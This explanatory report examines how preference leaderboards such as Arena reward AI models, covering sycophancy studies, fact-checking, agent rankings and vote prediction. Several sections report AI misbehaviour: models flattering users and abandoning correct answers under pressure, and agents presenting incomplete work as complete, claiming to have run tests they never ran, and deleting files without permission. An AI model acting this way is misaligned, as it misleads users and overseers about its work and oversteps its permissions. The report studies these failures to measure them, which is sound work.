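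Unlike voters in a battle, people in this test talked to the versions one after another, so they did not see two answers to the same message side by side. The researchers also asked which conversation they wanted to continue, and someone who has to name the better answer may think more about the advice. The researchers made the neutral version by having a second AI step remove affirming language, which could have made it colder than an honest friend would be.

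In another experiment, the group divided 1,364 people between the three versions and a group without AI for three weeks. People with the flattering version consistently found their conversations more helpful and felt better after them than those with the other versions. They also ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-world social contacts than people who had used the neutral version (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Longer experience did not turn these people against flattery, which complicates the lesson of the GPT-4o episode. The GPT-4o update may have flattered more crudely, or across many more kinds of request.

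Cheng and colleagues may have found some of the harm only because they compared the flattering version with a harsh one. In a further study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues compared the flattering version with the neutral one. After one conversation about a conflict, the flattering version did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

### Where flattery gains nothing

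People don't always reward more flattery. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one told to be objective, one told to be mildly flattering, one told to be strongly flattering, and one given no such instructions. Two hundred people discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one version and rated it on five-point scales. Separately, the researchers tested how often each version ended with the right answer after a mistaken user repeatedly pressured it.

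| Version | Right answers after pressure | Lead over the objective version in respect | Lead over the objective version in satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| No instructions | 59.6% | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Mildly flattering | 44.7% | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Strongly flattering | 8.7% | 0.81 | 0.52 |

The objective version was the most accurate and the least liked. Neither flattering version was liked significantly more than the model without instructions, even though the strongly flattering one gave up most of its correct answers. With only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a small gain in approval. Still, users' approval seems to level off once a model is agreeable enough.

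On three sets of questions in which users stated their opinions, the ordinary model already sided with them 72% to 80% of the time, while an even-handed model would do so about half the time. A developer may therefore gain little approval by making a typical model more flattering, but lose approval by making it as independent as the objective version.

The low ratings may have come from the objective version's manner as much as its opinions. Naveed and Fain did not vary the two separately and acknowledge that they can't tell which mattered. They also measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so participants never had to choose between a pleasant wrong answer and an unwelcome right one.

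*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) tests tone separately from agreement. People compared moral advice with a rewritten version that reached the same conclusion but was more receptive, meaning more open to the other person's view. On a scale from −2 to +2, where positive numbers favour the rewrite, the rewrite scored about 1.0 against human-written advice and about 0.2 against AI-written advice. The original AI advice was already more receptive than the human advice, which may explain the smaller gain.

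This result means an honest model can win approval by correcting the user tactfully, without changing its conclusion. It also makes votes for friendly answers harder to interpret. Arena's analysis linked a positive tone to winning, but some of that advantage may come from honest answers that were also courteous.

### Agreement in Arena's own votes

Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined votes from 12,759 Arena battles in which the user had made a claim. An AI judge rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit agreement. The more agreeable answer won in 28.4% of battles, and the less agreeable one won in 19.8%. In the remaining 51.8%, both answers were equally agreeable.

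The first two figures differ by 8.6 percentage points, a modest preference for agreement. Whether this is a preference for flattery depends on the claims, so the judge also classified each claim by its content and as valid, invalid or contested. The table gives the difference for several groups of claims, on Arena and in Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences collected from people in five countries to study diverse values.

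| User's claim | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's actions or work | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about facts | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +23.4 | −2.3 |

When users were right about facts, agreeable answers won more often, as they should. But the preference for agreement was 23.4 points for invalid claims about morals or relationships, which is worrying because a good answer would usually push back. This group may contain little more than 100 battles, in which case chance alone could move the figure by about 14 points either way. Even so, the result fits the experiments, in which flattery did best when people asked about their own conflicts. The preference for agreement was also stronger for high-stakes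 claims (16.3 points) than for low-stakes ones (7.8 points).

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple story that people generally prefer agreement and so teach models to flatter. That is a fair reading of the totals, since winning answers on Arena were only slightly more likely than losing ones to agree where they shouldn't have. But a small average difference can hide a large effect on the questions where flattery does the most harm, and that effect would barely affect Arena's overall rating.

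The votes can give a rough upper limit for that rating. When the two answers differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won 59% of the time. If a model were always the more agreeable one in the quarter of battles that contain a claim, and evenly matched with its rival in the rest, it would lead by about 15 points. The true advantage of flattery is probably much smaller, because this calculation also counts agreement with users who were right. An agreeable answer may also have won because a more capable model wrote it.

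Community Alignment offers the best evidence of people who don't reward flattery. Its raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer when a moral claim was invalid, and preferred it more clearly, by 7.7 points, when users made unsupported claims about themselves. The researchers suggest that Arena's visitors choose what they personally like, while these raters may have thought more explicitly about values. If so, the wording of the question and the choice of voters can reduce the reward for flattery. The two datasets also contain different conversations and answers, which could explain part of the difference.

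### Sycophancy and rank

If flattery wins many votes, sycophantic models should rank higher than their abilities warrant. Two studies from 2026 provide half of what is needed to test this. *Pander Score* (2026) measures how far a model's stated confidence in a claim shifts towards the view implied by the user's wording. It tested 18 models, and the current flagships scored from about zero (Anthropic's Claude Fable 5) to +28 (GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai). Every model went along with doubtful claims more readily when the user gave an instruction than in ordinary conversation.

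The other study, *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), tested how ten models responded to people describing conflicts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flattered least, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM 5.1 and Doubao Seed 1.8 were among the most flattering. Many models flattered more in personal conflicts than in work conflicts. The two studies used different tests and mostly different models, but both found a Claude model at the low end for flattery and a GLM model near the top.

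No published study appears to compare such scores with Arena rankings. Simply correlating the two would not settle much. With ten models, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and with 18 models, about 0.47. Differences in ability could also distort the result. If the strongest models happened to flatter least, sycophancy would seem to reduce a model's votes even if every flattering answer gained some.

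Arena could run a better test on its own records by adding agreement with false claims to the style control formula. Because that formula already accounts for each model's strength, the adjusted ratings would show which models rank higher because of flattery. An AI judge would have to label the claims and answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used one, and its verdicts matched human verdicts on about 92% of examples in their checks. This adjustment would also be easier to defend than the one for length, because agreeing with a false claim rarely makes an answer better.

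## Leaderboards rebuilt to meet the objections

Adding agreement with false claims to the style control formula would correct only one known bias. Scale AI, a group at Alibaba and Arena itself have made more basic changes to who votes, what voters have to do and what counts towards a score.

### Recruited voters

An operator that recruits its own voters can check who they are, drop those who click without reading, and compare the choices of different groups, such as nurses and programmers. This protects a ranking from spam votes better than login and bot checks do. But recruiting a nurse doesn't qualify her to judge an answer about tax law, and she may like a friendly answer as much as anyone else does.

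Scale AI, which sells human ratings to AI developers, runs a rival to Arena called SEAL Showdown. In March 2026 Scale AI listed 26 entries, each with about 7,400 to 23,800 votes. Llama 4 Maverick, whose customized version had once come second on Arena, tied for last. Seven models appeared in both an ordinary or chat version and a version that reasons at length before answering.

| Model | Rank of the ordinary or chat version | Rank of the reasoning version |
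|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1 | 11 |
| GPT-5 | 8 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 12 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17 | 18 |

The reasoning version ranked lower in six of the seven pairs. Gaps of one or two places may be due to chance, but the gaps of ten places for GPT-5.2 and sixteen for GPT-5 probably aren't. Extra reasoning helps most with problems that have a definite answer, so these voters either posed few such problems or often failed to notice the better answers. They may also have preferred the chat versions' tone. Length and formatting are a less likely explanation, because Scale's method includes style control.

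A fair comparison between Showdown and Arena would require ratings of the same models on the same dates, with the same adjustment for style. Even then, a difference in rankings wouldn't show which site has the better judges, because their voters also ask different questions. Finding out would require fact-checking a sample of battles from both sites. Scale, like Surge AI, has a commercial interest in the answer.

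### Expert-level prompts

Arena still lets anyone vote, but it now also ranks models on a selection of harder prompts. In November 2025 it introduced Arena Expert, which ranks models on expert-level problems from real work in many fields, and added categories for different occupations. A month later Arena called Arena Expert "a great way to differentiate between frontier models".

Harder prompts can separate models that perform equally well on easy ones, which helps when most leads are only a few points. They don't guarantee better voters, since anyone can paste in a question whose answers only a specialist could judge.

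The informed share may even be lower on such prompts than on ordinary ones. Suppose only the stronger of two models answers correctly in 20% of battles, and only the weaker in 10%. In the other 70%, both are right or both are wrong, and the votes split evenly.

| Voters | Stronger model's win rate |
|---|---|
| All recognize the right answer | 55.0% |
| 20% recognize it and the rest guess | 51.0% |
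| 20% recognize it and the rest pick it only 30% of the time | 49.4% |

In the last row, the stronger model loses even though it is right far more often. A ranking on expert prompts therefore addresses the complaint that visitors ask easy questions, but not the complaint that they can't judge the answers. Arena could address the second complaint by asking voters about their training.

### Raters who have to explain their choice

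Zhao and colleagues proposed that Arena ask voters for a written reason. In *Social Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) required one from trained raters who judged how well 15 models handle social situations. The researchers, most of them at Alibaba, spent $132,400 recruiting and training the raters and collected 17,676 votes, or about $7.50 per vote. At that price, Arena's 82 million votes would have cost more than $600 million.

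Each task gives a model a scene, the conversation so far and the name of the next speaker. In one scene, two former colleagues, Alex and Jamie, meet in a café. Alex's company has just raised money, while Jamie faces a reorganization and has worked three weekends in a row. The model writes Alex's thoughts and then his next words or actions. Raters see two anonymous versions and choose one, or say that both are good or both are poor. They also judge nine aspects separately, including how well the model understood the characters' emotions, intentions and beliefs, and whether Alex's behaviour was appropriate.

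At least three people judge every pair of replies, and the majority decides. If each rater independently picks the better reply 70% of the time, a majority of three picks it 78% of the time. But majority voting makes a shared bias worse. If the bias leads each rater to pick the better reply only 40% of the time, the majority picks it only 35% of the time. The design protects against the occasional careless vote, and relies on training and the written reasons to prevent bias.

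A developer can learn much more from the reasons than from a bare vote. Wang and colleagues sorted them into 100 criteria and found that six of the ten most common groups concerned behaviour. Models often recognized what the characters felt but did not calm a conflict or see a problem through to its end. The researchers also concluded that people judge social skill by whether a relationship improves over time. Their raters could only guess at that, because each model wrote a single turn. Raters may also think of a reason only after they have chosen.

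The task gives raters little chance to favor long, heavily formatted answers. Every model writes one turn in a scene and sorts its thoughts into the same categories, so extra headings or lists add little. A five-paragraph reply to Jamie's complaint about weekend work would also be out of place coming from a friend. If length hardly affects these votes, the reason may be the task just as well as the raters' training or the written reasons. Separating these explanations would require the same raters to judge ordinary chatbot answers, or untrained visitors to judge the café scene.

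The ranking has other limits. Its scenes come from a fixed set of 5,702, which developers could train on if they obtained it. No rater wrote the question or knows what its author wanted. An Alibaba model wrote the scenes, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max finished in the top three with GPT-5.1 and Doubao Seed 1.8, all with similar scores. Other Alibaba models ranked much lower, so the company's models had no general advantage. Each model took part in 700 to 1,120 battles, which gives a margin of error of at least 20 rating points either way, too wide to determine the order of the leaders.

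### Checking the facts separately

In July 2026 Arena added a separate check of whether answers are true, which none of the earlier changes tested, and it combines the results with the votes. Arena samples battles at random, splits the answers into single claims and keeps those that a web search could verify or refute, such as the age of the US president but not whether he is doing a good job. AI search agents estimate how likely each claim is to be true, and Arena corrects their estimates using a set of claims with verified labels. The answer with the higher average estimate wins the comparison on facts, and a wider gap counts as a stronger win.

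Arena then fits one Bradley-Terry score to both kinds of result, with a weight of 75% on votes and 25% on facts. In the simplest case, with only two models, this gives approximately

combined win rate = 0.75 × win rate in votes + 0.25 × win rate on facts

Suppose a popular model wins 30% of the comparisons on facts against its rival. If it wins 60% of the votes, its combined win rate is 52.5%, and it stays 17 rating points ahead. If it wins 55% of the votes, its combined win rate is 48.75%, and it falls 9 rating points behind. Arena expects the weight on facts to keep inaccurate models from reaching first place. This is plausible as long as the leaders' vote shares are close to 50%.

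The rules also avoid penalizing a model for answering that it doesn't know. When only one answer contains checkable claims, the comparison is a tie if those claims are mostly true, and the other answer wins if they are mostly false. A model can't reach the top by avoiding claims altogether, because visitors rarely vote for empty answers.

Arena has checked more than two million claims in this way. On the main text leaderboard, answers contained five claims on average, and 87% of the claims were true. If every answer had exactly five claims and errors were independent, about half of answers would contain at least one false claim. The real share is probably lower, since errors tend to cluster in difficult answers. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) also warns that the check is "very pedantic". Even so, voters evidently see false claims often.

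Accuracy and popularity were only weakly related. As the weight on facts increased, OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models rose or stayed level, while Claude and Gemini models fell or stayed level. Most of the models with the highest vote scores lost points. This would be expected even if voters didn't prefer false answers, because models selected for an unusually high score on one measure usually do less well on any other measure that is only weakly related to it.

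This check addresses the objection about correctness more directly than style control does. But averaging claims treats a wrong date and a wrong dose as equally serious. It also rewards padding with obvious truths. An answer with one true and one false claim scores about 50%, and adding eight well-known facts would raise it to 90% without making the false claim any safer. The ranking depends on AI fact-checkers and the sources they find, and readers see it only if they switch it on.

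### What Arena counts when agents do the work

Arena has dropped the paired vote altogether for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as web search or a computer's command line. In the ranking that Arena (2026) launched in June, each session gets one randomly chosen model. Arena measures the results and calculates

effect of a model = average result with that model − average result across all models

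with every model counting equally in the second average. If users confirm success in 70% of tasks with one model and the average is 64%, its effect is six percentage points. Random assignment matters because it prevents one model from getting more than its share of easy tasks, except by chance.

The first version of the ranking averaged five measures.

| Measure | What counts | Where the judgement comes from |
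|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The last approval or disapproval of a task | The user's click |
| Praise or complaint | Whether praise outnumbers complaints | The user's messages, as Arena classifies them |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepts a fix after correcting the agent | The user's response |
| Recovery from errors | How many commands the agent needs after a failed one | The computer's error messages |
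| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist | The record of tool calls |

The last two don't depend on anyone's taste, so a friendly tone can't improve them. But they measure only narrow technical failures. Inventing a statistic in a report, for example, does not count as a "tool hallucination". The other three measures, which make up 60% of the average, still depend on whether the user is satisfied.

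A user's satisfaction with finished work should be more informative than a preference between two chat answers, because people can run a program, find that it fails and complain later in the session. Arena counts their last verdict. However, agents wrote roughly 1,000 lines of code in each coding session, far more than most people will inspect. Arena also found that agents sometimes presented incomplete work as complete, which it calls "bluffing". Users may then approve work that doesn't do what they asked for.

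Users who give no feedback can also bias the scores, even when agents are assigned at random. Suppose two agents each succeed in 600 of 1,000 tasks. With the first, a fifth of users click a feedback button whatever the result, so the clicks correctly show 60% success. With the second, a fifth of satisfied users click but only a tenth of disappointed ones, which gives 120 approvals and 40 disapprovals, or 75% success. The second agent looks better only because more of its disappointed users leave without clicking.

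The choice of measures also changes how models rank. Arena revised its signals on November 18, 2026. Four days later, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), based on more than a million sessions, showed task completion, praise or complaint, steerability and command-line reliability. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index by 107 points, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 was eight points ahead of it in task completion. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked above the older GPT-6 Astra on the index but below it in task completion. Someone who mainly wants finished work may therefore not choose the top-ranked model.

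### Unauthorized actions and false reports

Users never learn about some serious failures, so their reactions can't reflect them. In October 2026 Arena introduced its Alignment Index, which measures how well agents do what people intended, comparing 27 models across 90,000 real sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models, and newer generations did better than older ones. But Arena still found leading models that deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't.

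An agent that writes "all tests passed" without running any will please its user, at least for a while, and a preference vote would reward it. A record of the agent's commands can show that no tests were run, whatever the user thought of the message.

The record can show whether an agent ran a test or deleted a file, but whether it had permission is harder to establish because that depends on what the user meant. A request to "clean up this folder" might cover old drafts but not the only copy of a contract. Somebody has to interpret the conversation, and with 90,000 sessions, AI models probably do much of that work. Their verdicts need checking against people's because AI judges have biases too. In September 2026, Arena reported that language models used as judges preferred their own answers 70% more often than people did.

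Measuring rare failures also takes many sessions. If the 90,000 sessions were spread evenly, each model would have about 3,300. A model that deletes files without permission in 1% of them would do so about 33 times, and chance could put the measured rate anywhere from 0.7% to 1.3%. The index can identify a model that misbehaves far more often than the others, but it can't reliably rank models that all misbehave in about 1% of sessions.

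### Predicting votes before people cast them

Unlike these checks, Arena's AutoEval, introduced on July 30, 2026, is meant to reproduce the votes more quickly. Arena trained a reward model on millions of past votes to score any answer. When a new model appears, Arena takes real prompts that another model has already answered, has the new model answer them too, and scores both answers with the reward model. The Bradley-Terry formula, applied to single answers instead of whole models, turns the difference between the two scores into a predicted chance of winning. Arena uses these predictions as the new model's votes, combines them with human votes on the other models, and calculates a rating in the usual way. The rating is ready in under an hour. Arena labels it "AutoEval" and updates it once enough people have voted.

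To test the method, Arena trained the reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and predicted the ratings of models released later. The predicted and live rankings had a correlation above 0.98. When two models were more than 10 points apart, visitors later agreed with AutoEval's choice of the better one over 90% of the time, and beyond 15 points they always agreed. The reward model also predicted human choices 8% to 10% more accurately than leading language models used as judges.

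This is a strong result for a forecast of Arena's own ranking. It doesn't show whether the ranking is correct, because both sides of the comparison contain the same preferences. The table shows four invented models whose live ratings are their quality plus a style bonus unrelated to quality.

| Model | Quality | Bonus for style | Live rating | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1500 | 0 | 1500 | 1502 |
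| B | 1490 | 30 | 1520 | 1519 |
| C | 1480 | 5 | 1485 | 1486 |
| D | 1470 | 40 | 1510 | 1508 |

The predictions ranked the models B, D, A, C, as the voters did. Their rank correlation is 1 with the live ratings and 0 with quality. A reward model that gave no bonus for style would measure quality better, but it would score lower on Arena's test because it would disagree with the voters.

The reward model may even miss errors that voters would catch. Voters can notice when two answers contradict each other, but the model scores each answer separately, so it can't use the contradiction to spot an error. It can learn to recognize common falsehoods from past votes, but only if voters rejected them often enough.

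With AutoEval, nobody can flood a new model with dishonest votes in its first hours, because all the votes then come from the reward model. Arena suggests using AutoEval to shortlist the most promising models from a large pool before a full test with human voters. A developer with access to it could use it the same way to compare a hundred private variants in the time that live voting needs for a few, and choose the one whose manner best suits past voters. Later human votes would correct only the part of its score that came from luck, as with any private variant.

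In October 2026, Arena reported that it had trained an image generator, FLUX.2-dev, on five million preference votes and explicit quality criteria, and that the model had reached second place on Arena's own image leaderboard. That may be a real improvement for images, where much of what people want is a matter of taste. Wen and colleagues' experiment with a reward learned from Arena votes suggests more caution for chatbots.
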